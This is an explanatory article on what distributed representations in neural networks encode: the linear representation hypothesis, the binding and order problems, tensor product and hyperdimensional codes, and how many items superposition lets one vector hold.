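# What distributed representations in neural networks encode, and why it is hard to measure

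## What is a distributed representation?

In a distributed representation, a neural network represents each item as a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many items. Cognitive scientists developed the idea in the 1980s. Today it matters most to interpretability research, which tries to work out what information about an input a network's activity patterns carry.

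A unit, or neuron, computes one number, called its activation. Units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function (a common choice replaces negative sums with zero). Training adjusts the weights until the final layer gives good answers, and nobody chooses what the units in between should stand for. For each input, a layer of d units produces a list of d numbers, called the activation vector or hidden state. In a language model, a network that predicts how a text continues, each layer has one such vector for every word or piece of a word, often with thousands of entries.

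### Local and distributed codes

The simplest code gives each item its own unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation and argue that it often works better to spread each item over several units that other items also use. Four units that are either on or off are enough to compare the two codes.

| Item | Local code | Distributed code |
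|---|---|---|
| chimpanzee | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 0 |
| gorilla | 0 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 1 |
| gibbon | 0 0 1 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
| onion | 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 1 |

The local code needs a fifth unit to represent a fifth item, while the distributed code has used only four of its sixteen possible patterns. In general, n units give a local code n patterns and a distributed code 2ⁿ. The distributed code can also represent similarity. Under the local code, a gorilla is as unlike a chimpanzee as it is unlike an onion, because no two items share an active unit. Under the distributed code, the first two units are active for every ape.

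Because of that overlap, what the network learns about one animal can carry over to others. Suppose an output unit should come on for things that like onions, and that its four incoming weights start at zero. Training presents the chimpanzee and raises the weights from all active units equally until the output reaches 1. In the local code, one weight goes to 1 and nothing else changes. In the distributed code, three weights go to ⅓ each, so the gorilla and the gibbon each score ⅔, though the network has had no information about either. Hinton and colleagues, who also use apes and onions in their example, call this automatic generalisation. If the network then learns that gibbons do not like onions, the corrections lower the weights from the first two units. After enough practice on both facts, the weight from the third unit, the only one that distinguishes a chimpanzee from a gibbon, is 1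 and the others are 0, so the gorilla's score drops to 0.

The onion's pattern also includes the third unit, so its score rises from ⅓ after the first lesson to 1 at the end, and the network now wrongly predicts that onions like onions. This error is called interference, and it comes from the same mechanism as the generalisation. The distributed code is also harder to read. In the local code, an active first unit means only "chimpanzee", whereas the third unit in the distributed code is active for both chimpanzees and onions. These have no obvious property in common, so an observer who looks at that unit alone learns little.

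Hinton and colleagues show that a distributed code for a continuous quantity, such as the position of a dot, becomes more accurate as its units become less specific. Each unit covers a round zone of the space and switches on when the dot falls inside it. The pattern changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a zone, so accuracy depends on how many edges lie along a path. For n zones of radius r in a space of k dimensions, accuracy is proportional to n·rᵏ⁻¹. Doubling the radius in six dimensions therefore makes the code 32 times as accurate. In a local code, where each unit covers its own small cell, accuracy is proportional only to the kth root of n. The distributed code has this advantage only when there are few dots at once, because many different arrangements of crowded dots switch on the same units.

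### Features as directions

If a single unit has no clean meaning, the prevailing view is that meaning is carried by a direction in the space of activation vectors. For example, multiplying a distributed pattern from the table entry by entry with the list (½, ½, 0, 0) and adding the results gives 1 for every ape and 0 for the onion. "Is an ape" is a feature of this code, meaning a property of the input that the activation vector carries, and its direction runs midway between the axes of the first two units. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the further an input's vector reaches along the furriness direction, the furrier the thing is.

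Word vectors made the idea popular. As Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, researchers found in 2013 that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". One fixed vector, added to "king", leads to the neighbourhood of "queen". The linear representation hypothesis extends this to networks in general:

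h(x) ≈ a₁(x)·f₁ + a₂(x)·f₂ + … + aₘ(x)·fₘ

Here h(x) is the activation vector for input x, each fᵢ is a fixed direction that belongs to one feature, and aᵢ(x) is the strength of that feature in x. In the version from *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025), only a few strengths are nonzero for any one input, and the number of features m is much larger than the number of dimensions d. The formula describes how features combine to form h(x). *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats the ability to recover each strength with a linear function as a separate assumption, because directions that outnumber the dimensions cannot all be at right angles and so interfere with each other.

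Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which all features are linear directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version is false because, for instance, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, since finding a feature that isn't linear doesn't rule out that others are. The survey proposes testing one claim at a time, with the model, layer, feature and dataset fixed in advance.

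The choice of feature can greatly change the result. In one experiment that the survey describes, researchers trained linear probes (small models that predict a property from activation vectors) to recover the state of the board from a network that had learned Othello from records of moves. Probes for "black" and "white" stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99% at a middle layer. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one description into the other, so the lower accuracy reflected a poor choice of features more than information missing from the network. The dataset matters too. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of analogies of the king–queen type on early tests and under 30% on a larger test.

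### Order and binding

Adding vectors is convenient, but it leads to the order problem, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The vectors for "dog", "bites" and "man" have the same sum as the vectors for "man", "bites" and "dog", so no method can recover who bit whom from the sum alone.

The binding problem is the same loss in a different setting. If a picture shows a green square and a blue circle, and the code adds up the vectors for green, square, blue and circle, the sum is the same as for a blue square and a green circle. It records all four properties but not which color belongs to which shape. Word order can be seen as a kind of binding too, since a sentence ties each word to a position, or to a role such as the one who bites.

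Hinton and colleagues illustrated the problem with two dots in a plane. If one group of units codes horizontal position and another codes vertical position, two dots switch on two units in each group, but the activity doesn't show which horizontal position goes with which vertical position. They also noticed a problem with a single object. For example, an output unit might need to respond to green squares and blue circles, but not to green circles or blue squares. The weights for green and square must together exceed some threshold, and so must those for blue and circle, so all four weights must add up to more than twice the threshold. But the weights for green and circle must together stay at or below the threshold, as must those for blue and square, so the same four weights must add up to at most twice the threshold. No choice of weights can meet both conditions. When only one object is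 in view, the vector does determine which combination is present, but no linear readout can pick out this pair of combinations.

One solution is to give each combination, such as "green square", its own unit. This works, but ten colours and ten shapes then need a hundred units instead of twenty, and each further attribute multiplies the total. For sentences, Hinton and colleagues suggest an arrangement that needs fewer units, with one group for the agent and another for the patient, the one to whom something happens. Each group can hold a distributed pattern for any item, so "dog bites man" differs from "man bites dog", as long as the network represents only one bite at a time.

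### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) turned this difficulty into an argument against connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind by networks of simple units. They start from what they call systematicity. Anyone who knows English and understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". The obvious explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, and that the mind's operations depend on the arrangement. The networks of the time, as Fodor and Pylyshyn describe them, had nodes that stood for things and links that passed activation between nodes. Such a network could represent one thought without being able to represent the other.

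Fodor and Pylyshyn anticipate the reply that a network could have units for words in roles, such as John-as-agent and Mary-as-patient. They object first that the unit for John-as-agent has no more in common with the unit for John-as-patient than with one for "has a handle", so the scheme doesn't explain systematicity. Second, it can't distinguish some sentences with two clauses. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" activates the same units as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". Larger units, such as agent-of-loving-Mary, would distinguish them, but the network would need about as many units as the language has sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

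They accepted that networks can handle structure. A network can implement a Turing machine, the standard model of a general-purpose computer, and can then process symbols as well as any other machine. But they argued that the network would then describe the hardware, and the theory of the mind would still be the classical one. *Systematicity redux* puts this as a dilemma: connectionism either fails to explain systematicity, or explains it by implementing a language of thought and so offers no alternative to one. Paul Smolensky's 1990 tensor product representation was an early attempt to get structure into a distributed code. It binds each item to its role by multiplying their vectors.

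The dilemma is much less of a problem for someone who wants to know what a trained network's vectors contain, because they would be very glad to find that the network implements a tidy symbol system. The complaint about John-as-agent still applies, though, because a useful account has to show how the same John remains recognisable in different roles.

Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, restated the problem for modern deep learning. Training fixes a network's weights, and so largely fixes how information flows through it, but which colour belongs to which shape changes with each input. They divided the problem into segregation (carving raw input into separate things), representation (keeping the properties of those things apart inside the code) and composition (using the things to draw new inferences). Their example is a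 red apple beside a green pear. A network could keep the two apart by learning different features for each object, but it would then have two unrelated kinds of red and no easy way to compare them, which is much the same problem as with the two Johns. One remedy they survey gives each object its own vector, in a shared format. They concluded that existing networks could not bind flexibly. That conclusion fits current language models badly, since these routinely keep track of who did what to whom, though how they do it remains unclear.

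### Encoded, decodable, used

Saying that a vector "encodes" the order of the words may mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the order. A stronger claim is that the order can be decoded from the vector, which always depends on the decoder, since a linear function may fail where a larger model succeeds. A different kind of claim is that the network itself uses the information to produce its output.

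These claims are not equivalent, even in the four-unit code. After the first lesson about onions, the weights are ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ and 0. The gorilla and the gibbon differ only in the fourth unit, so any observer can tell them apart by looking at it. But the difference doesn't affect this output, which is ⅔ for both animals, because the fourth unit's weight is 0.

Conversely, failing to decode information from a system does not prove that the system doesn't use it. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it first. Each step of the computation depends on the hidden content, but the encrypted numbers are designed to be unreadable. The technique is too slow for many practical purposes, and nobody suggests that ordinary networks encrypt their activations.

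Several authors distinguish information from use. Lee and colleagues separate the formation of a representation (from input to vector) from its use (from vector to output), and complain that work on the linear hypothesis often conflates them. *Representation with a capital 'R'* reserves the capital letter for codes that have a function within the system. The philosopher Rosa Cao lists four senses of "representation" in her slides *What are representations for?* (2022), including activity that varies with some quantity of interest and anything that carries information for a user.

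Lampinen and colleagues credit Cao with the working criterion that a pattern of activity counts as a representation to the extent that an observer can reliably decode the expected content from it and that intervening on it changes the system's behaviour in the expected way. In the four-unit network, "is an ape" meets this criterion, because the direction (½, ½, 0, 0) reads it out and switching off the first two units in the gorilla's pattern reduces the output from ⅔ to 0. The difference between gorilla and gibbon does not meet it, at least for the onion output.

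The criterion is sensible but strict, since an encrypted computation would fail it for any ordinary reader. Its larger limitation is that a researcher must first propose a feature to test. Lampinen and colleagues describe a small network that learned to report two properties of its input, one simple and one highly non-linear, and got both right on every new example. In the layer just before the output, the simple property accounted for over half of the variation in activity and the non-linear one for about 5%. Both properties meet the criterion, but a researcher looking for the main patterns in that layer would find the simple property at once and could easily miss the non-linear one.

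## How do algebraic codes store order and binding?

To find out what a learned code contains, a researcher has to propose a feature and test for it. An algebraic code requires much less guesswork because its designers chose its vectors and operations. One operation binds two vectors together, another combines several bound pairs into a single vector, and a third, unbinding, recovers an item from the result. These codes are known as vector symbolic architectures or hyperdimensional computing.

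### Tensor product representations

*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) describes a structure as a set of roles and the fillers that occupy them. In "dog bites man", the dog fills the agent role and the man fills the patient role. In the string *aba*, the letter *a* fills the first and third positions and *b* fills the second. Order is therefore a kind of binding. Since each filler comes with its role, the order of the pairs doesn't matter, so they can safely be added together.

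The first step is to choose a vector for each filler and each role, for instance:

dog = (1, 0), man = (0, 1), agent = (1, 0), patient = (1, 1)

Dog and agent can have the same numbers because fillers and roles have separate spaces. The second step binds each filler f to its role r by an outer product, written f ⊗ r. This is a table with one row for each entry of f and one column for each entry of r, where each cell is the product of the two entries. The third step adds the tables. The example leaves out the verb, which is the same in both sentences.

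| Sentence | Dog's binding | Man's binding | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog bites man | dog ⊗ agent: rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) | man ⊗ patient: rows (0, 0) and (1, 1) | rows (1, 0) and (1, 1) |
| man bites dog | dog ⊗ patient: rows (1, 1) and (0, 0) | man ⊗ agent: rows (0, 0) and (1, 0) | rows (1, 1) and (1, 0) |

The two sentences now have different codes, though they contain the same words and the same roles. In general, the code for n pairs is

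T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ

### Getting a filler back

In the matrix for "dog bites man", the first column is (1, 1), the sum of dog and man, because both role vectors have a 1 in their first entry. The second column is (0, 1), which is man. Subtracting the second column from the first gives (1, 0), which is dog. This is the same as multiplying the matrix by the vector (1, −1), called the unbinding vector, or dual vector, for the agent role. Its dot product with agent is 1 and its dot product with patient is 0, so it keeps the agent and cancels the patient. The unbinding vector for the patient role is (0, 1), and it returns man. The same two vectors return man as the agent and dog as the patient when applied to the matrix for "man bites dog".

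The general rule has the same form. If uᵢ has a dot product of 1 with rᵢ and 0 with every other role in use, then

T uᵢ = f₁(r₁·uᵢ) + f₂(r₂·uᵢ) + … + fₙ(rₙ·uᵢ) = fᵢ

Smolensky proves that this recovers every filler exactly if two conditions hold. Each role can have only one filler, because otherwise unbinding returns the sum of its fillers. The role vectors in use must also be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Zhang and McCoy (2026) argue in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that trained language models use codes of this kind. They get all the unbinding vectors at once by writing the role vectors as the columns of a matrix and inverting it. Here the role matrix has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and the rows of its inverse, (1, −1) and (0, 1), are the two unbinding vectors.

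Exact unbinding requires the role vectors to be linearly independent. Suppose we add a third role, instrument = (0, 1). Then patient = agent + instrument, so a dog in the patient role gives exactly the same matrix as a dog that is both agent and instrument, and no unbinding vector can separate the two cases. A role space of d dimensions therefore allows at most d roles if every reading is to be exact. The fillers only have to differ from one another, because unbinding returns each one unchanged.

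Another method is to multiply by the role vector itself instead of an unbinding vector. This is simpler and can be used with any set of roles, but it is accurate only when the roles are at right angles. Multiplying the matrix for "dog bites man" by agent gives (1, 1), an equal mixture of dog and man. Multiplying it by patient gives (1, 2), two parts man to one part dog. Smolensky calls the unwanted part an intrusion. Its size relative to the right answer is (rⱼ·rᵢ)/(rᵢ·rᵢ), where rᵢ is the role in the query and rⱼ is the role that intrudes. This ratio depends only on the role vectors, so it can be calculated before any sentence is stored.

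### Back to Fodor and Pylyshyn

Smolensky began this work in response to Fodor and Pylyshyn, who had objected that a unit for John-as-agent has nothing in common with a unit for John-as-patient. In a tensor product, both bindings contain the same filler vector for John, and unbinding recovers it from either one. But if the two role vectors are at right angles, the bindings are too, so comparing them directly would show no similarity.

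The algebra also provides operations that work the same way whatever the fillers are. Multiplying the matrix for "dog bites man" on the right by the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, −1) gives the matrix for "man bites dog". The multiplication swaps the two role vectors and leaves the fillers alone, so it would also turn "John loves the girl" into "the girl loves John". Smolensky shows that removing the first item of a list, or taking one branch of a tree, is also a single linear map and doesn't require unpacking the structure first. This is a good answer to the charge that distributed codes cannot have systematic structure, but it is weaker as an explanation of why minds are systematic, since a network could use such maps but doesn't have to.

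One agent role and one patient role are not enough to encode a sentence with two clauses, such as "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally". Unbinding the roles gives John + Bill and Mary + Sally, which leaves open who loves whom. One remedy is to make the role itself a product, so that John's part of the code becomes John ⊗ loves ⊗ agent. This separates the two clauses here, but it would fail if both verbs were "loves". A more general remedy is to code each clause as a matrix and then bind that matrix to a role such as "first clause".

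### The cost

Both remedies make the code larger. Binding a filler of d entries to a role of e entries produces a table of d × e numbers, and each further level of nesting multiplies the size by e again. If every vector has 512 entries, one level takes 262,144 numbers and two levels take about 134 million.

The number of units a tensor product needs depends on how its fillers and roles are coded. The scheme with a hundred units, one for each combination of ten colours and ten shapes, is a tensor product in which every filler and every role has one active unit. If the colours are instead patterns over four on–off units, and the shapes serve as roles with ten independent vectors, forty units are enough. Smolensky shows that most earlier schemes for structured data were special cases of the tensor product. For example, a network with one group of units for the agent and another for the patient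 has distributed fillers and one-unit roles.

Nesting is harder to encode because an embedded clause has a different size from a word, so the two cannot simply fill the same slot. Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, notes that the size of a tensor code grows exponentially with the depth of nesting, and that Smolensky suggested a hard limit on depth for this reason. Plate's solution was a binding operation whose output has the same number of dimensions as each input vector.

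### Circular convolution

Plate takes the outer product and adds up its entries in groups. For two vectors a and b with three entries each, the nine products fall into three groups of three:

c₀ = a₀b₀ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁

c₁ = a₀b₁ + a₁b₀ + a₂b₂

c₂ = a₀b₂ + a₁b₁ + a₂b₀

In each line, the two indices in every product add up to the same number, if counting starts again from 0 after 2. This operation is called circular convolution, and its result c has the same length as a and b. A sentence is represented as the sum of its convolved role–filler pairs. That sum is also a vector of the same length, so it can fill a role in a longer sentence.

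Squeezing n² products into n sums loses information, so it is surprising that b can be recovered at all. The unbinding operation, circular correlation, multiplies by the entries of a once more. Its first entry is

a₀c₀ + a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ = (a₀² + a₁² + a₂²)·b₀ + six other products

Plate draws all the entries of a and b at random, with mean 0 and variance 1/n. The squares then add up to about 1, so the first term is close to b₀. Each of the six other products contains two different entries of a, so its sign is random, and the products tend to cancel. With n entries there are n(n − 1) such products, each with a variance of 1/n³, so together they have a variance of about 1/n. This is as large as the variance of b₀, so decoding even a single pair gives about as much noise as signal. But the noise points in a random direction, so the dot product of the result with b is close to 1, and its dot product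 with an unrelated vector is close to 0.

An exact inverse usually exists too, but Plate recommends it only for a special class of vectors, because for ordinary random vectors it amplifies whatever else is in the sum.

### Multiplying sign vectors

A simpler code uses vectors whose entries are all +1 or −1 and binds two of them by multiplying them entry by entry. Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I*, credit Ross Gayler with proposing it in 1998. The result keeps only the diagonal of the outer product. Since every entry multiplied by itself is 1, binding with the same vector a second time undoes the first binding.

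Eight entries are enough for an example:

| Item | Vector |
|---|---|
| agent | + + + + − − − − |
| patient | + + − − + + − − |
| dog | + − + − + − + − |
| man | + + + − − + − − |
| cat | − + + + + − + − |

Multiplying agent by dog gives (+ − + − − + − +), and multiplying patient by man gives (+ + − + − + + +). The code for "dog bites man" is their sum, (2, 0, 0, 0, −2, 2, 0, 2). The code for "man bites dog" is (2, 0, 0, 0, 2, −2, 0, 2), so the two sentences again have different codes.

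To find the agent of "dog bites man", multiply its code by agent. The result is (2, 0, 0, 0, 2, −2, 0, −2), which is not the vector for dog. Writing the product out shows why:

agent × (agent × dog + patient × man) = dog + agent × patient × man

The agent vector cancels in the first term, but the second term remains as crosstalk. In the example, this crosstalk zeroes the dog's entry in four of the eight places and doubles it in the other four. A tensor product has enough dimensions to cancel the second term completely, but a fixed-length code does not.

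### Codebooks and clean-up

The remedy is a codebook, a stored list of every vector that could be the answer. A clean-up step compares the noisy result with each entry, usually by a dot product, and returns the entry with the highest score. Here dog scores 8, cat 4 and man 0, so the answer is dog. Repeating this for the patient role gives man 8, dog 0 and cat −4.

Cat scores 4 by chance, though it doesn't appear in the sentence. Two random sign vectors of n entries have a dot product of about 0, give or take √n, while a vector's dot product with itself is n. With eight entries, the chance variation is about 3 and a true match scores 8, so the two are easy to confuse. With 10,000 entries, the variation is 100 and a match scores 10,000. This is why fixed-length codes use very long vectors and choose them at random. Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel (2020), in *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures*,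 note that two random real vectors of 10,000 entries almost always lie within five degrees of a right angle. Finding how many pairs one vector can hold before a wrong item scores highest takes a separate calculation.

Clean-up works because the noisy vector only has to identify an item, and the codebook then supplies the exact vector. Plate calculates that identifying three pairs of items from a set of 1,024 takes just under 60 bits, which is very little for a vector of 512 numbers. Clean-up cannot recover an item that is missing from the codebook, whereas a tensor product returns even an unfamiliar filler exactly and needs a list only to identify it.

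Plate tested circular convolution with vectors of 512 entries. Each person's vector was a sum of shared features, such as "being" and "person", and its own random part. The code for "Mark ate the fish" added a vector for eating to the two bound pairs and rescaled the total. Unbinding the agent gave a score of 0.62 for Mark, 0.47 for John and 0.41 for Paul. John and Paul scored close to Mark because they are also people, and an error would probably have picked the wrong person rather than, say, bread. For "John ate", which has no object, the best match for the object scored only 0.07, so a low score can reveal an empty role. The codes for "John saw the fish" and "The fish saw John", which would be identical if they were plain sums of words, had a dot product of 0.33, about what the shared vector for seeing contributes alone.

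Nesting weakened the matches. Plate encoded "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish" in a vector that was still 512 numbers long. When he unbound the agent of the inner sentence in one step, Mark scored only 0.27, against 0.23 for the next-best candidate. When he first unbound the inner sentence and replaced the noisy result with the closest vector in the codebook, he recovered the stored vector for "Mark ate the fish". Unbinding the agent from that vector gave Mark a score of 0.62, as before. This two-step method works only if the codebook already contains the whole inner sentence.

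### Permutation for order

For sequences there is an even cheaper operation, which is to shuffle a vector's entries by a fixed rule. A common choice moves every entry one place to the right and the last entry to the front. If ρ stands for one such shift and ρ² for two, the sequence a, b, c becomes

s = a + ρ(b) + ρ²(c)

Shifting s back two places turns ρ²(c) into c, the third item. The other two items stay scrambled and act as noise, and comparing the result with the codebook then identifies c. The number of shifts serves as the role, so no position needs its own vector.

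The shuffled vector must not resemble the original, which is another reason to use random vectors. The vector for "dog" in the table above would be a poor choice because its signs alternate. Shifting it two places leaves it unchanged, so "dog" in first position would have the same vector as "dog" in third.

Permutation also fixes a weakness of the other two operations. Circular convolution and elementwise multiplication give the same result in either order, so with general-purpose roles, "the agent of the object" and "the object of the agent" have the same code. With sign vectors, "the agent of the agent" multiplies the agent vector by itself, which gives a vector of all ones that no longer identifies the role. Shuffling one of the two vectors before binding avoids both problems.

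A sequence can be encoded by shuffling each item's vector according to its position and adding the results. Sequences that share items in the same positions then have similar codes, which is useful when searching for similar sequences. Kleyko and colleagues also describe a version that multiplies the shuffled vectors, a × ρ(b) × ρ²(c), where ρ is the shuffle. Changing a single item then produces a practically unrelated vector, so this version is suited to telling sequences apart. Neither version treats nearby positions as similar, so if an item is missing at the start, every later item is in the wrong position.

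If a code holds the pairs *ab* and *cd* together by position, they are indistinguishable from *ad* and *cb*. Smolensky points out that a code can keep them apart by recording neighbours instead, with roles such as "comes just before *b*". Neighbour codes can also fail. Plate describes an older method that binds each item to the next, so that recalling one item cues the one after it. If an item occurs twice, it has two successors and recall can go wrong. An algebraic code therefore stores only the kind of order its designer chose, and two codes for the same sequence can fail on different questions.

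### What is known in advance

A researcher can know an algebraic code's atoms, its operations and the form of its errors before looking at any particular vector.

The atoms are the vectors for the basic roles and fillers. The designer either has the full list or knows the distribution that produced it. Even with this knowledge, a single entry in a code with random atoms is no more informative than a single unit in a trained network, and information can be read only by operating on whole vectors.

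The operations differ between codes. Schlegel and colleagues compare eleven fixed-length codes, and the table shows four of them alongside the tensor product.

| Code | Atoms | Binding | Unbinding | A single pair comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor product | independent role vectors | outer product | multiply by the unbinding vector | exactly |
| Circular convolution | random real numbers | circular convolution | circular correlation | with noise |
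| Sign vectors | random +1 and −1 | multiply entries | multiply again | exactly |
| Binary vectors | random 0 and 1 | 1 where the entries differ | the same again | exactly |
| Complex numbers of size 1 | random angles | add angles | subtract angles | exactly |

Once several pairs share a vector, only the tensor product with independent roles still gives exact answers.

The operations are explicit, so anyone can expand a query on paper, as in the sign-vector example, and see which term is the answer and which are errors. In a tensor product, each error is a share of another filler, and the intrusion formula gives its size. In a random fixed-length code, the dot products between the leftover terms and unrelated items average zero, and their spread depends on the length of the vector and the number of pairs. A designer can therefore predict how often clean-up will fail. The prediction assumes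 that the atoms are independent, which was not true of Mark and John in Plate's test.

Kleyko and colleagues stress that recovering the contents of a finished vector requires knowing how the designer put it together, as well as having the codebook. If the vector is a sum of role–filler pairs and the role is known, one unbinding and one pass through the codebook will find the filler. If the role is unknown too, the simplest method is to try every possible pair, which takes a million comparisons for a thousand roles and a thousand fillers. Each further vector in the product multiplies that total by the number of candidates for that vector.

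## How much can one vector hold?

Superposition means storing several items in one vector by adding their vectors. Each new item makes the others harder to read out, and eventually some are misidentified. For random vectors, a short calculation shows when these errors begin. Trained networks need a more general argument because their vectors are learned.

### Crosstalk

Suppose a designer draws a codebook of m random sign vectors with d entries each, and adds up k of them. To check whether v₁ is in the sum, take the dot product of the two:

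v₁·(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ) = d + v₁·v₂ + … + v₁·vₖ

The signal is d. As before, the dot product of two different random vectors is about 0, give or take √d, so each of the other k − 1 terms has a variance of d. The crosstalk noise is the sum of these terms, which has a variance of (k − 1)d and so a typical size of √((k − 1)d).

In a sum of 50 vectors with 1,000 entries each, a vector that is in the sum scores 1,000, give or take about 221, and one that is not scores 0, give or take about 224. The signal is about 4.5 times the noise. In general, the ratio is about √(d/k) for k vectors of d entries, so a vector twice as long can hold twice as many items at the same ratio. Bound pairs and shuffled vectors also behave like random vectors, so the calculation applies to sentences and sequences.

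Whether a ratio of 4.5 is good enough depends on the size of the codebook. Any particular wrong item outscores the right one only about once in 1,300 tries, but a large codebook contains many wrong items. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2017) derives the probability that the right item outscores all the wrong ones. For a sequence of 50 items stored in a vector of 1,000 entries, its formula gives an error rate of about 1.4% with an alphabet of 27 symbols and about 12% with a vocabulary of 1,000 words.

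They also give a simpler and slightly pessimistic approximation. Keeping the error rate below ε takes about

d = 4k·ln((m − 1)/(2ε))

entries. For 50 items and an error rate of 1%, this is about 2,160 entries with a vocabulary of 1,000 and about 3,550 with a vocabulary of a million. A vocabulary a thousand times larger needs only 64% more entries. Schlegel and colleagues found the same pattern when they stored ten items in each of their eleven codes, and *Recursive Binding on a Budget* (2026) reports it for a newer code based on tensor products.

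The kind of random vector doesn't matter much. The formula is the same for sign vectors, for the real-valued vectors of circular convolution and for complex numbers of size 1. Complex vectors did much better than most others in tests by Schlegel and colleagues, who counted each complex number as one dimension. The advantage disappears if each complex number counts as two numbers, as it does for Frady and colleagues.

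They also trained a linear network with 1,000 units to recall sequences, letting it learn both the vectors for the items and how to read them. Its accuracy rose to that of random vectors but no higher. The weights that carried the network's state from one step to the next stayed fixed and random, so this result is weak evidence about networks that can learn every part of their code.

### Is this item in the vector?

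Checking whether one particular item is present, rather than choosing the best match, requires a threshold. Mirus, Stewart and Conradt (2020), in *Analyzing the Capacity of Distributed Vector Representations to Encode Spatial Information*, measured how many random vectors they could add before stored items became hard to tell from items that weren't stored. They used the cosine, which is the dot product divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. The cosine between the sum and an unrelated vector averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. Their loose criterion requires a cosine above 2/√d, and their strict one requires 3/√d.

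A stored item has a cosine of about 1/√k with the sum, so on average it reaches the loose threshold when k is below d/4 and the strict one when k is below d/9. At those limits about half the stored items are below the threshold, so the measured counts are somewhat lower.

| Entries | Loose, measured | d/4 | Strict, measured | d/9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | about 50 | 64 | about 25 | 28 |
| 512 | about 100 | 128 | about 50 | 57 |
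| 1,024 | about 200 | 256 | about 100 | 114 |

A larger codebook also needs a stricter criterion. The loose criterion wrongly accepts about 2% of absent items, which is roughly one false alarm in a codebook of 50 but more than twenty in a codebook of 1,000. The strict criterion would give about one false alarm in a codebook of 1,000.

### Bits per entry

A word from a vocabulary of 1,000 carries about 10 bits, and a symbol from an alphabet of 27 carries fewer than 5. To compare codes fairly, Frady and colleagues calculate how many bits of information about the original sequence a reader can recover. By their formula, the vector with 50 words yields about 410 bits despite its 12% error rate, or 0.41 bits per entry. The vector with 50 letters yields only 0.23 bits per entry, though almost every answer is right.

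The maximum is nearly 0.4 bits per entry for 27 symbols and a little over 0.5 for large codebooks. Estimates based on Plate's earlier analysis were only 0.11 to 0.15. But a vector holding the maximum is so full that many individual answers are wrong, so getting reliable answers requires storing less.

These figures assume that the reader decodes each item separately and treats the rest as noise. But crosstalk is not really random once the vectors are fixed, so a reader who has identified some of the other items can subtract them. In the example with 50 items, subtracting 40 of the other 49 reduces the noise from 221 to 95, and subtracting all of them removes it. A wrong guess increases the noise, because it leaves the right vector in the sum and subtracts one that isn't there.

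*Efficient Decoding of Compositional Structure in Holistic Representations* (Kleyko, Bybee and colleagues, 2023) compared ten decoders on vectors of 500 entries. The best ones combined this kind of subtraction with a method that looks for a small set of codebook vectors that explains the whole sum at once. They recovered 1.40 bits per entry with a codebook of 5 symbols, 1.34 with 15 and 1.26 with 100, up from previous records of 1.20, 0.85 and 0.60. More than one bit per entry is possible because each entry of the sum can take more than two values. In a sum of 50 sign vectors, it can take 51.

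The improvement required several orders of magnitude more computation than the simplest decoder. It also disappeared when the researchers clipped every entry of the sum to the range from −1 to 1, and the simple decoders then did best.

Choosing the vectors more carefully can also improve a code. Deng and Raviv (2025), in *Efficient Vector Symbolic Architectures from Histogram Recovery*, build them from error-correcting codes. Their construction can provide 32,768 sign vectors, each with 1,024 entries, of which no two have a cosine above 0.0625. Among that many random sign vectors, the closest pair would have a cosine of about 0.19. The structure also allows an efficient decoder that is guaranteed to recover every item in a small enough sum, even with limited noise.

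None of these numbers is a limit on the vector itself. If each of its 1,000 entries lies between −1 and 1 and can be read to the nearest hundredth, the vector can hold about 7,650 bits, by a formula in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026). With unlimited precision there would be no limit. How much one vector can hold therefore depends on how the items are encoded and how they are read out.

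### Linear and non-linear readers

In a trained network, the items in the sum are features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, by Nikhil Garg, Jon Kleinberg and Kenny Peng, separates two claims about them. The familiar claim, linear representation, is that h(x) is a sum of the features' vectors fᵢ, each multiplied by its strength aᵢ(x). The second, linear accessibility, is that each feature also has a probe vector pᵢ whose dot product with h(x) is within some tolerance ε of aᵢ(x) for every input under consideration. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng assume that at most k of the m features are active at once, with strengths between −1 and 1.

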